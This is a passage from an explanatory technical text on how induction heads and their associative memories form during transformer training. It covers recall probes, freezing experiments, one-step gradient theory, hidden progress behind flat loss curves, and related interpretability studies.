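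The evidence for the two parts of this order differs in strength. The key-query matrices cannot be learned before $W_O^2$, at least in this model and within 300 iterations. For $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$, one order is only easier than the other, and in ordinary training the two probably develop side by side. Freezing gives better evidence than the timing of curves in a single normal run, because one matrix might learn before another without the second depending on it.

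Bietti and colleagues also measured recall for $W_K^1$ both on all positions and only on those below 64, and the early positions reached high recall much sooner. Their explanation is that the second-layer head needs to find only one earlier occurrence of a trigger, and the first is usually near the start. A character that makes up 5% of the text occurs somewhere in the first 63 positions in about 96% of sequences, and one that makes up 1% occurs there in about 47%. Late positions therefore contribute little to training, although this matters less if a model encodes the distance between tokens and can learn "one step back" once for the whole sequence.

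*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* also studies how the key-query matrices learn with $W_O^2$ already trained. But induction heads don't always learn in this order. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024), a theoretical analysis of a different transformer, trains the second attention layer last, after each relevant first-layer head has learned to attend almost entirely to one position.

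### Why the loss can stay flat while a matrix learns

A small calculation shows how a matrix can become full without much effect on the loss. Suppose the second layer puts a share $\alpha$ of its attention on the right token, and $W_O^2$ would give that token a score of $\beta$ if it received all the attention. The token's actual score is then $\alpha\beta$. If the other 64 characters all score zero, which ignores whatever the rest of the attention adds, the loss is

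$$\ln\left(1 + 64\, e^{-\alpha\beta}\right)$$

| | $W_O^2$ empty ($\beta = 0$) | $W_O^2$ full ($\beta = 10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention uniform at position 100 ($\alpha = 0.01$) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Attention on the right token ($\alpha = 0.99$) | 4.17 | 0.003 |

Filling $W_O^2$ alone lowers the loss by only 0.1 nats, although its recall rises from about 1.5% to 100%. Correcting the attention alone does not change the loss, as in the first freezing condition. Almost all of the drop comes once both are in place. Someone who saw only the loss curve would think the learning happened at that moment, and might credit it entirely to the matrix that finished last.

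Different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can also produce the same loss. For example, the loss is 0.36 both when $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$ and when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$. Recall ignores scale, so it might be 100% in both cases.

Recall probes are more informative when a matrix has learned only some of its pairs. Bietti and colleagues found three changes to the data that slowed in-context learning: fewer triggers, fixed triggers that were rare characters, and random triggers in place of fixed ones. All three make the loss fall more slowly, so the loss curves alone would hardly have suggested that they affect different matrices. From the individual probes, the team hypothesised that the first two changes slow $W_O^2$, while random triggers mainly slow the key-query matrices. The hypothesis is plausible because fewer or rarer triggers leave fewer output tokens in the data to learn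 from, and random triggers increase the number of pairs that $W_K^2$ has to store.

Averaging the loss over all tokens also hides how little the model has learned about copying early in training. When Bietti and colleagues trained the full model, with $W_F$ and with the loss on all tokens, the loss first fell quickly as the model learned the global bigrams. The recall of $W_O^2$, one of the matrices needed for copying, also rose early, but predictions on repeated triggers improved only a little. Most of the early fall in the average loss therefore did not come from copying.

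### Hidden progress in other tasks

Researchers had already found that networks can make steady progress while the loss stays flat in tasks without induction heads. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities. The input is a random string of $n$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network must learn from examples which $k$ positions count. The wrong set of positions gives the right answer exactly half the time, even if only one position is wrong, so a nearly correct set is no more accurate than guessing.

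Most training curves showed a long plateau and then a sudden drop in error. Across a million trials, none succeeded especially early, and the time to success depended mostly on the initial weights rather than on the training examples. Both findings are evidence against a random search that eventually gets lucky, since some such searches would succeed early. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all the time before convergence. The largest change in any weight since the start of training reveals progress that loss and accuracy do not, and its curve looks different when the network trains on noise.

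Progress measures are numbers computed from the state of a model that predict how much more training it needs. The size of a weight change is one example, and it indicates that something is growing. A recall score is more specific because it also indicates which pairs a matrix has learned.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The networks soon fitted these pairs perfectly but failed on the rest until around 10,000 passes through the data, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues analysed a finished network and found that it turns each number into rotations at five frequencies and adds the angles.

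They could then compute two new measures on earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except those five, and the excluded loss is the loss after removing only those five. Both changed continuously before the jump in test accuracy. Here too, the general method had already formed when the jump came. The jump happened while weight decay, a constant pull towards smaller weights, was removing the memorised answers.

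Attention itself can form during the plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to output the sum of each pair of neighbouring numbers modulo 17. They measured the share of attention on the positions that each answer depends on. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but this share rose notably, as part of an overall rise from near 0 to near 0.8.

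They also multiplied the attention to the correct positions by a constant from the start of training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.2 and 0.5 made it much longer. The plateau disappeared when they started a new network with the attention weights and embeddings of a trained one, but not when they started it with the trained feed-forward layer or with the trained embeddings and output layer.

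This is consistent with the freezing experiment, in which $W_O^2$ has to be learned first. The model learned $W_O^2$ quickly, and Bietti and colleagues attributed the slow remainder of in-context learning to the key-query matrices, so a model that starts with $W_O^2$ already learned still needs time to learn those matrices.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, obtained a similar result in an eight-layer model with 44 million parameters outside the embeddings. They trained it on invented biographies containing details such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned how common each answer was, then stayed on a plateau, and only afterwards learned facts about individuals. They then trained new models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns with patterns from a reference model saved at different points in its training. Patterns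 from after the plateau made the plateau disappear. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse for learning the facts than those of an untrained model, because they concentrated on the type of fact and gave little weight to the person's name. During those steps, the model's predictions improved while its attention became less suitable for learning the facts.

### Splitting the loss of language models

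These tasks all have one dominant skill, so a plateau is easy to see. The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, but this average may hide many sudden drops. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by tracking the loss on individual tokens in fixed passages, in more than 110 training runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a short interval and then stayed on a lower plateau. In repeated runs, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time.

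The drops in individual tokens' loss had similar shapes but happened at very different times in training, with many early and progressively fewer later on. Wang and colleagues could use the distribution of these times and one shared shape to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. When they gave more weight to training samples whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen period, the validation loss fell 11% faster. Their result makes it hard to treat a smooth loss curve as evidence of smooth learning, but it doesn't show which parts of the model changed when a token's loss dropped.

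One token may also depend on several skills. In adding 3-digit numbers, for example, a model has to add the right digits and sometimes carry a one. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss twice, by example and by direction in the space of all the model's weights. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the loss on example $x$ at one checkpoint, and let $\delta$ be the change in the weights up to the next. If $b$ runs over a set of perpendicular directions of length one, the loss on $x$ changes by approximately

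$$\sum_b (b^\top g_x)\,(b^\top \delta)$$

Each term is the slope of the loss along one direction multiplied by how far training moved the weights in that direction. The method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature, sums the terms over time, and groups examples whose losses fall together along the same direction.

In a small transformer trained on addition, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of examples had one, compared with 45% for two random digits. Grouping with POLCA raised that share to 97%. About 36% of the POLCA groups also had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had levelled off, while none of the ordinary-loss groups did.

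In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical constructions, such as noun phrases in apposition. Nobody had to name a skill in advance, but Kangaslahti and colleagues had to label the groups afterwards, partly by inspecting examples. They tested only small models with very frequent checkpoints, and they point out that one direction may mix several concepts. A direction also generally spans many matrices, so the method would not have assigned a breakthrough to $W_K^2$ in particular.

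Measures of single heads can do that without a target memory. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimates the effective complexity of one head's weights on a chosen kind of text. In a two-layer model with two induction heads, this measure peaked several thousand steps later for one head than for the other. However, it does not show which pairs of vectors a head connects.

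Experimenters can also split the loss by type of error, which gives a more exact diagnosis than the total loss but requires knowing the parts of the task. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) trains a small attention model to answer questions about a subject and a relation, such as a person and their birthplace. In one experiment, the loss stayed for a time at $\ln 8$, or about 2.08, because the model used the relation but ignored the subject, giving eight suitable answers equal probability. In a second experiment, a loss that counted any answer of the right type as correct fell to zero while the loss for the subject was still high.

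### Storage is not use

A recall probe measures what a matrix stores, and the loss measures how well the whole model predicts. The two separate completely when the key-query matrices are frozen, because $W_O^2$ still learns but the model cannot copy. The recall score alone would wrongly suggest that it could, while someone looking only at the loss curve would miss what $W_O^2$ had learned.

The gap can persist even after a second matrix has learned. In their theoretical analysis, Bietti and colleagues note that predictions stay near chance after $W_O^2$ has learned its associations, and often even after $W_K^2$ has too. A tester could therefore report perfect scores on two of the three target memories for a model that can hardly do the task. The attention share that Gopalani and Hu measured is closer to how the model behaves in practice, since it comes from running the model on real sequences,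 but it does not show whether later layers use what attention retrieves.

The loss also has an advantage over any probe because it doesn't depend on a hypothesis about the mechanism. If the model had learned to copy in a way that didn't use the three target memories, recall could have stayed near chance even though the loss fell to zero and showed that the model had learned the task.

Bietti and colleagues could list their target memories in advance because the embeddings were frozen, but researchers usually have to work backwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, notes that they typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can easily miss a structure that the model builds and later abandons, like the early attention patterns in the biography experiment.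 *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures of hidden progress that assume nothing about the task, but acknowledges that they are harder to relate to a particular algorithm.

Loss curves sometimes do show important steps. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), transformers trained on sequences of algebraic facts showed the same series of drops and plateaus in loss across training runs. One sharp drop came when the models learned to copy facts from the context, but later skills, such as ruling out impossible answers, developed more gradually. The drops showed when the models had learned something, but the researchers had to write a separate test for each suspected mechanism to find out what it was.

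## Can one gradient step write the memory

The freezing experiment showed that $W_O^2$ can learn before the key-query matrices do. Bietti and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why. In an idealised setting, three gradient steps can write the whole induction head, first on $W_O^2$, then on $W_K^2$, then on $W_K^1$. Each step writes one target memory, up to a scale factor.

The setting is considerably simpler than the freezing experiment:

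| | Theorem | Freezing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | One per sequence, occurring twice | Five per sequence |
| Other characters | Uniformly random | Shakespeare frequencies |
| Loss | Only on the token after the second trigger | On every output token from the second occurrence on |
| Data per step | Infinite | 512 sequences |
| Embeddings | Overlaps small enough to neglect | Random, in 128 dimensions |
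| Trained matrices at the start | Zero | Random |
| Order of training | One matrix at a time, one step each | All matrices that are not frozen, together |

### What a gradient step stores

Suppose a matrix $W$ receives a vector $x$, and the model gives token $k$ the score $w_U(k)^\top W x$. If the right answer is $y$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this score is $\hat p(k \mid x)$, the probability the model gave to $k$, minus 1 if $k = y$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is therefore a sum of outer products:

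$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(\hat p(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}\{k = y\}\big)\, w_U(k)\, x^\top$$

Now average over the data. If $W$ starts at zero, every $\hat p(k \mid x)$ is $1/N$. If all answers are also equally common, one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad \mu_k = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k], \quad \mu = \mathbb{E}[x]$$

The gradient step pairs each output embedding with a difference between two means. Any part of $x$ whose mean is the same for every answer cancels out, even if it is large in individual examples.

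Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with an input that contains the answer and something irrelevant, $x = w_E(y) + p_t$, where the position $t$ is random. The mean position embedding $\bar p$ appears in both $\mu_k = w_E(k) + \bar p$ and $\mu = \bar w_E + \bar p$, where $\bar w_E$ is the mean token embedding. The difference is $w_E(k) - \bar w_E$, with no trace of position. With orthonormal embeddings, the score of $k$ for an input that contains token $j$ at any position is

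$$w_U(k)^\top W_1\,\big(w_E(j) + p_t\big) = \frac{\eta}{N}\left(\mathbf{1}\{k = j\} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

After one step, the correct token always has the highest logit, so recall is 100%. However, its logit exceeds the others by only $\eta/N$. With 65 tokens and $\eta = 1$, its probability rises from 1.54% to 1.56%, which hardly changes the loss. With $\eta = 500$, it would reach 97%.

### Copying survives uniform attention

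The same calculation works for $W_O^2$. In the theorem's data, the sequence ends with the second occurrence of the trigger, and the right answer is the token that followed the first. Both key-query matrices are still zero, so attention is uniform and the second layer returns an average over all $T$ positions.

As in the freezing experiment, that average always contains the right answer, here with a weight of $1/T$. The other tokens are random and have the same distribution whatever the answer is, so they cancel. Leaving aside for now what the first layer has added to each position, the difference of means is

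$$\mu_k - \mu = \frac{1}{T}\, W_V^2\,\big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big)$$

so for the remapped embedding $u_j = W_V^2\, w_E(j)$ of a token $j$, the matrix now gives

$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2\, u_j \approx \frac{\eta}{NT}\,\mathbf{1}\{k = j\}$$

This is the target memory of $W_O^2$. Uniform attention makes the signal $T$ times weaker, but it still singles out the right token.

The cancellation depends on the uniform distributions. In Shakespeare, the character after an output token depends on that token, so the cancellation would be incomplete, and some of the signal for $k$ would go to characters that often follow $k$.

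### Why the other two steps have to wait

While $W_O^2$ is zero, the second layer's attention has no effect on the prediction, so the gradient for $W_K^2$ is exactly zero. Once $W_O^2$ can copy, more attention to a token raises that token's score, so more attention to the position of the right answer lowers the loss.

To learn this, $W_K^2$ needs a key that distinguishes the position. The first layer still averages uniformly, so the key at position $t$ contains the tags of all tokens up to $t$, each with weight $1/t$. Suppose the trigger is at position 49 and its output token at position 50, in a sequence of 256. The trigger's tag has weight 0.020 in the key at position 50, but only about 0.0065 in the average key, because earlier keys lack the tag and later keys give it less weight. Over many sequences, the other tags average out and this excess remains, so the step associates each trigger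 with its own tag.

The third step depends on both earlier ones. If position 50 attends more to position 49, its key contains more of the trigger's tag. This matters only if $W_K^2$ responds to the tag and $W_O^2$ turns the extra attention into a higher score for the right token. Because the trigger may first occur anywhere, $W_K^1$ learns to connect every position with the one before it, although more weakly at later positions.

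*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* repeats the derivation with vectors for the distance between tokens instead of absolute positions, and obtains the same $W_O^2$. From the second step on, it further simplifies the second layer by having queries and values contain only the token's own embedding, and keys contain only what the first layer has added. This makes the algebra manageable but hides a side effect of the first step.

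### Associations that the probe does not test

The first layer adds an average of tags to every position, and the second layer averages these vectors too. The right answer therefore reaches $W_O^2$ by two routes: as a plain embedding, and as a tag in the vectors at its own and all later positions. With $\Phi_1 = W_O^1 W_V^1$ for the matrix that turns an embedding into a tag, the complete difference of means is

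$$\mu_k - \mu = \frac{1}{T}\, W_V^2\,\big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big) + \frac{\tau}{T}\, W_V^2\, \Phi_1\,\big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big), \qquad \tau = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t = t_o}^{T} \frac{1}{t}\Big]$$

where $t_o$ is the position of the output token after the first trigger. The same step thus writes a second set of associations, from the tag "comes after $k$" to the output $k$. With $\tilde u_j = W_V^2\, \Phi_1\, w_E(j)$ for the remapped tag of $j$, their strength is

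$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2\, \tilde u_j \approx \tau \cdot \frac{\eta}{NT}\,\mathbf{1}\{k = j\}$$

If the first trigger is equally likely to be at any earlier position, $\tau$ is about 0.98 for $T = 256$, so the unwanted associations are almost as strong as the wanted ones. The unwanted ones would be stronger if output tokens tended to come early. For example, $\tau$ is about 3.3 when the output token is always at position 10.

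Tags in the values would harm a finished induction head. Suppose the head has to continue $a$ with $b$ and attends perfectly to the earlier $b$. The vector at that position contains the embedding of $b$ and the tag "comes after $a$". If the values include both, $W_O^2$ scores $b$ at 1 and $a$ at 0.98, in units of $\eta/(NT)$. The small overlaps between random embeddings could easily reverse that order. This cannot happen in the simplified derivation, because its values contain no tags.

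The recall probe of $W_O^2$ would give 100% with or without these associations, because all of its inputs are plain embeddings remapped by $W_V^2$, and the tags are nearly orthogonal to them. To detect the associations, the tester can also feed the matrix each remapped tag $\tilde u_k$ and check whether $k$ gets a high score. Adding candidates would not help, since the probe already includes every output token as a candidate. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* allows for such associations by writing each trained matrix as its target memory plus a remainder of "other associations", but a recall probe measures this remainder only where it interferes with recall of a listed pair.

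### A test of the first step with finite data

Bietti and colleagues tested how well one step works on $W_O^2$ when neither the data nor the dimension is infinite. They used batches of 32 sequences with 256 tokens each, or 8,192 tokens per batch, and $K = 5$ triggers. They computed the matrix that a single gradient step would produce and then measured its recall on the usual 65 pairs. With $M$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and the mean output embedding $\bar w_U$, the one-step score is

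$$R_1 = R(\hat W_1), \qquad \hat W_1 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(w_U(y_i) - \bar w_U\big)\, x_i^\top$$

The formula omits the step size, since recall does not depend on scale.

Recall rose with both the dimension and the number of batches, for different reasons. With few examples, the irrelevant tokens have not averaged out. In the theorem's setting, with 65 tokens, $T = 256$ and exactly orthogonal embeddings, a rough calculation suggests that the signal for a correct pair equals the typical sampling noise after about 1,200 sequences. Reliably ranking the correct token above the other 64 would take ten to twenty times as many.

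More data cannot remove the overlaps between embeddings. By the earlier estimate for a memory of 65 pairs, a wrong score has a typical size of 0.14 in 128 dimensions and 0.61 in 16. In 16 dimensions, the largest of the 64 wrong scores would usually exceed the correct score of 1. A low dimension also makes sampling noise worse, because each irrelevant token adds a little to the scores of many others. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* later analysed this interaction for a one-layer model.

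The test supports the claim that one step can write the copying pairs into $W_O^2$ from a finite sample, with several triggers and imperfectly orthogonal embeddings. It does not test the steps on $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$, which depend on the first step's result, including any errors. It also leaves out the unwanted associations, because $x_i$ contains only token embeddings and not the first layer's output.

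### Training all the matrices together

Ordinary training updates all of a model's matrices at every step. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* shows that the order can arise without anyone imposing it. It trains a two-layer attention model to find the label of an item in a list of $n$ item-label pairs. If the weights start at zero and the model trains on the whole distribution, the weights can move in only 19 directions, and in experiments only three of these matter at the end. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the query attend to the right label, and the third makes the model output that label.

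The paper proves that when those three strengths are trained together, the output's strength reaches one half first, followed by the second layer's attention and then the first layer's. This takes time proportional to $n$ for the output, because the right label makes up about $1/n$ of a uniform average, and $n^2$ for the second layer's attention, because its signal also passes through the first layer's uniform average. The proof supports $W_K^2$ learning before $W_K^1$ more firmly than the freezing experiment did, but it still assumes infinite data and exactly orthogonal inputs.

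In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) object to simplifications in earlier theory, including sequential training and frozen weights. They analysed attention-only models trained on natural text, with all weights learned at once from small random values. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix has grown in proportion to $s\eta$, the value matrices roughly to $(s\eta)^2$ and the key-query matrices roughly to $(s\eta)^4$. Early on, $s\eta$ is far below one, so the output matrix has grown much more than the others.

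In a three-layer model trained on simple stories with a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

This supports the order, but not the claim about what the output matrix stores. In their model, the output matrix also receives the current token directly and first learns which tokens usually follow it. Bietti and colleagues call these patterns global bigrams and assign them to $W_F$, not to the target memory of $W_O^2$. A recall probe for copying might find little in the output matrix at that stage, even though the matrix was learning quickly.

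These results don't prove that the opposite order must fail, but *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves this for a different task, in which a one-layer transformer has to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol. If uniform attention is trained for one gradient step before the output weights are trained, a substantial error remains for at least one choice of symbol, regardless of the step size, the initial output weights, or how long the output weights are trained afterward. The attention gradient passes through the output weights, which at that point contain no information about the symbol. Training does work if the output weights take one step first, then attention takes one step, and then the output weights are fully trained.

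That schedule updates the output weights again at the end, whereas the three steps for the induction head never return to $W_O^2$. Updating $W_O^2$ again would probably help in a full model. Once attention works, the association from "comes after $a$" to $a$ raises the score of a wrong token, so further gradient steps on $W_O^2$ should weaken that association.

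## When predictions improve while the probe score falls

In ordinary training, $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ keep changing after the induction head has started to work. When Bietti and colleagues trained all layers together, this late change slightly lowered both matrices' probe scores, possibly because training had produced a better way to combine them. A target memory that fits a matrix early in training may therefore no longer fit it later.

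### Training all layers together

For this experiment, Bietti and colleagues put $W_F$ back and trained the model to predict every token. They used three random triggers per sequence, drew output tokens uniformly, and set the dimension to 128. The learning rate was 1, five times the rate in the freezing experiment, and they tracked the probes for 500 iterations.

The KL divergence of $W_F$ from the Shakespeare frequencies dropped within the first iterations. The recall of $W_O^2$ also rose early, but the key-query matrices trained more slowly, which probably delayed copying. Later in training, the recall of $W_O^2$ fell slightly and the divergence of $W_F$ rose slightly. Bietti and colleagues describe this as a competition between the two matrices.

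Neither matrix had matched its target before the drift began. The recall of $W_O^2$ stayed below about 70%, and the divergence of $W_F$ never fell far below 1 nat. Random triggers may explain part of that divergence. A character that makes up 5% of the text is one of the three triggers in about 14% of sequences, and in those sequences its successor is drawn uniformly. Until the induction head works, the best $W_F$ can do for this character is a mixture of 86% Shakespeare frequencies and 14% uniform. If 30 of the 65 possible successors never follow it in Shakespeare, the mixture gives those 30 a total probability of about 6.5%. These successors add about 0.5 nats to the divergence if the program replaces zeros with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and 1.1 nats with $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$.

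Once the induction head handles the triggers, the uniform part of $W_F$ is no longer necessary, so on this account the divergence should have kept falling. But it rose, so the late drift must have a different explanation.

### What $W_F$ can do with the copied token

Bietti and colleagues suggest that the cause is the position of $W_F$ in the model. It comes after the second attention layer, so its input contains the output of $W_O^2$ as well as the current token. Suppose the current token is $a$ and the head has copied $b$, so that $W_O^2$ adds $\beta\, w_U(b)$ to the residual stream. Leaving out positions and tags, the score of a candidate $v$ is

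$$s(v) = \beta\,\mathbf{1}\{v = b\} + w_U(v)^\top W_F\, w_E(a) + \beta\, w_U(v)^\top W_F\, w_U(b)$$

The first term is direct copying, and the second is the part of $W_F$ that the KL probe measures. The third comes from associations between output embeddings, which no target memory includes. The third term contains nothing useful at the start of training because $W_O^2$ does not yet copy anything.

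The third term could be most useful with random triggers, when the model has to decide whether to copy at all. Suppose $a$ has occurred once before, followed by $b$, and the prior probability that $a$ is a trigger is $\rho = 0.14$. If $b$ follows $a$ 30% of the time in Shakespeare, the earlier pair is weak evidence of a trigger, and Bayes' rule gives a probability below 1%. If $b$ follows $a$ only 0.1% of the time, the probability is about 71%. Starting from the global scores $\log \pi_b(v \mid a)$, the ideal addition to the score of $b$ is

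$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)\, N\, \pi_b(b \mid a)^2}\right)$$

With $N = 65$, this is 0.03 in the first case and 7.8 in the second. Direct copying adds the same $\beta$ in both cases. The third term lets the model adjust how much it adds to the copied token, for example by raising it for characters that rarely follow anything. The model cannot adjust this amount separately for every combination of $a$ and $b$, because $W_F$ is linear.

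The trained model's behaviour resembles this ideal. Bietti and colleagues observed that it often followed the induction head, but tended to follow the global bigrams when the head's output was already one of the bigrams' top predictions. This is sensible because a common successor is weak evidence of whether its predecessor is a trigger.

The ideal feed-forward layer in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* responds only to the current token, so the third term is missing and the contributions of context and global knowledge add up. The paper also tested a trained model on 1,000 prompts in which the name of a capital city was followed several times by one word and several times by another, pairs the model had not learned in training. As expected, the model chose a word more often the more often that word had appeared. It was more likely to fall back on global knowledge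 when the two words were equally frequent, which fits simple addition because neither word then gets more than half of the boost from context. But it was also more likely to do so when one word had nearly all the occurrences, even though the boost should then be strongest. Simple addition therefore does not fully describe this model, although the result does not show which layer causes the difference.

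### A lower score without forgetting

If $W_F$ and the induction head both contribute to the prediction, $W_F$ can move away from the Shakespeare frequencies while the predictions stay perfect. Suppose a non-trigger character has two possible successors with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and they have followed it in those proportions so far in the sequence. If the head adds 4 times each successor's share to that successor's score, the more common one gains 2.4 and the other 1.6. A $W_F$ that matched the frequencies exactly would then make the model overconfident, predicting about 0.77 and 0.23. For the model to predict 0.6 and 0.4, $W_F$ alone has to predict about 0.4 and 0.6. Its divergence from the Shakespeare frequencies rises from zero to 0.08 nats and it ranks the less common successor first, even though the model's prediction is exactly right.

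The recall of $W_O^2$ can fall for a similar reason. Once $W_F$ processes its output, $W_O^2$ no longer has to turn each token into that token's own output embedding, as long as $W_F$ can complete the conversion. A revised probe could test both routes together by replacing $W_O^2$ in the recall formula with

$$(I + W_F)\, W_O^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and represents the direct route. If recall stayed high for this product while it fell for $W_O^2$ alone, $W_F$ would have taken over part of the copying. If both fell, the model would probably have lost some pairs.

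Bietti and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility, and other explanations also fit the curves. For instance, if the scores in $W_F$ grew, its divergence could rise even if their ranking stayed the same. Each pair accounts for 1.5 percentage points of recall for $W_O^2$, so a few pairs with small margins could also explain a slight fall.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a more drastic change of strategy and tested its cause. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after seeing two labelled images. One of the two always showed the same character, so the model could copy its label from the context. Each character also kept its label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label instead.

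Swapping the two labels in test sequences showed which strategy dominated. At first the model followed the swapped labels, as an induction head would. Later it gave the label from training, although it still needed that label to appear somewhere in the context. Over the same period, the second-layer heads switched from attending mostly to the label beside the matching image to attending mostly to the other label. Someone who tracked only attention to the matching image's label would conclude that the second layer had unlearned its task.

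However, when Singh and colleagues inserted the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, the model's behaviour barely changed at any point after the initial learning phase. The model had stopped copying labels by matching images, but the second layer was not the reason. Instead, the first layer's heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

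A similar swap could test the drift in $W_O^2$ and $W_F$. If the two matrices have adapted to each other, putting an earlier $W_O^2$ back into the late model should raise its recall but worsen the model's predictions.

### How the data change the probes

The training data also affect how quickly each matrix approaches its target. Bietti and colleagues attributed the slowdown with fewer or rarer triggers to $W_O^2$, which then has fewer output tokens to learn from, and the slowdown with random triggers to the key-query matrices. These are hypotheses drawn from the curves, and most of the comparisons change more than one thing at a time. The "rare" triggers were the five characters ranked sixth to tenth by frequency, while the frequent fixed trigger was the single most common character. Those five together may occur as often as the most common one, so the data with rare triggers may not have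 contained fewer output tokens. The cleanest comparison is between one and five random triggers, where only the number changes.

Theoretical work supports the explanation for random triggers. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed a one-layer model whose input vectors already include the previous token, so it needs no previous-token head. Each sequence has one of $N_{\text{trg}}$ possible triggers. After one gradient step on the value matrix and one on the key-query matrix, the key-query matrix stores each trigger's pair with a strength proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, because each trigger appears in only $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ of the sequences. In Bietti and colleagues' data, going from five fixed triggers to five random ones out of 65 characters makes each possible trigger active 13 times less often on average. Learning should therefore be faster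 with more triggers per sequence and slower with a larger set of possible triggers.

The data can also determine which solution a key-query matrix relies on. In Kawata and colleagues' training sequences, the same number $\ell$ of irrelevant tokens comes before the first trigger and between the first output token and the second trigger. The model can therefore find the output token by position alone. With $\ell = 3$, for example, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the output token at position 5. The gradient step stores both this shortcut and the induction pairs. If $\ell$ varies, the shortcut spreads over many pairs of positions and each becomes weaker, but the induction pairs keep their strength. With $q_\ell$ for the probability of each length, the ratio of the two strengths is approximately

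$$R_\ell = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

and the induction head wins if this is below a threshold proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The ratio is 1 if $\ell$ is always 3, and about 0.27 if it is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8. In an experiment with two possible triggers, the shortcut dominated the matrix in the first case and the induction pairs in the second. A recall probe that used only triggers and tags would probably give a high score in both cases, since the induction pairs were present in both. But a model that relies on the shortcut fails when the two stretches differ in length.

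Bietti and colleagues also compared two ways of drawing the output tokens, uniformly or from the Shakespeare frequencies for the trigger, with three random triggers in both cases. Recall for $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ was higher with uniform outputs, perhaps partly because they are more varied. Another possible reason is that $W_F$ already predicts many of the Shakespeare-like outputs. If it gives an output token a high probability, the prediction error is small and so is the gradient that reaches the induction head. Recall for $W_K^1$ was about the same in both settings. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the previous-token head being useful at all positions, whatever the outputs are.

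The difference also affected the models' behaviour. Models trained on uniform outputs copied well whether the test outputs were uniform or followed the Shakespeare frequencies. Models trained on Shakespeare frequencies were less accurate when the test outputs were uniform.

### Comparing scores between settings

Some differences between recall curves come from the probe itself. When triggers are fixed, the probe of $W_K^2$ tests only those triggers, which Bietti and colleagues acknowledge is an easier task. With one fixed trigger, the score can only be 0 or 100%, and with five it moves in steps of 20 points. With random triggers, the probe tests all 65 characters, so a score of 80% means 52 correct pairs. A matrix that scores 100% on one fixed trigger has stored far fewer pairs. For a fairer comparison, the tester could score the random-trigger model on only the characters that serve as fixed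 triggers in the other model, with the same candidate tags.

Recall also counts every pair equally, while training gives more weight to frequent pairs. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) derives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an associative memory, in which the term for each input $j$ is multiplied by that input's frequency $p_j$. At equal error, a pair that occurs ten times as often gets an update ten times as large. For a single batch, as in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, the batch frequencies replace $p_j$, so a pair absent from the batch has no term of its own in the gradient.

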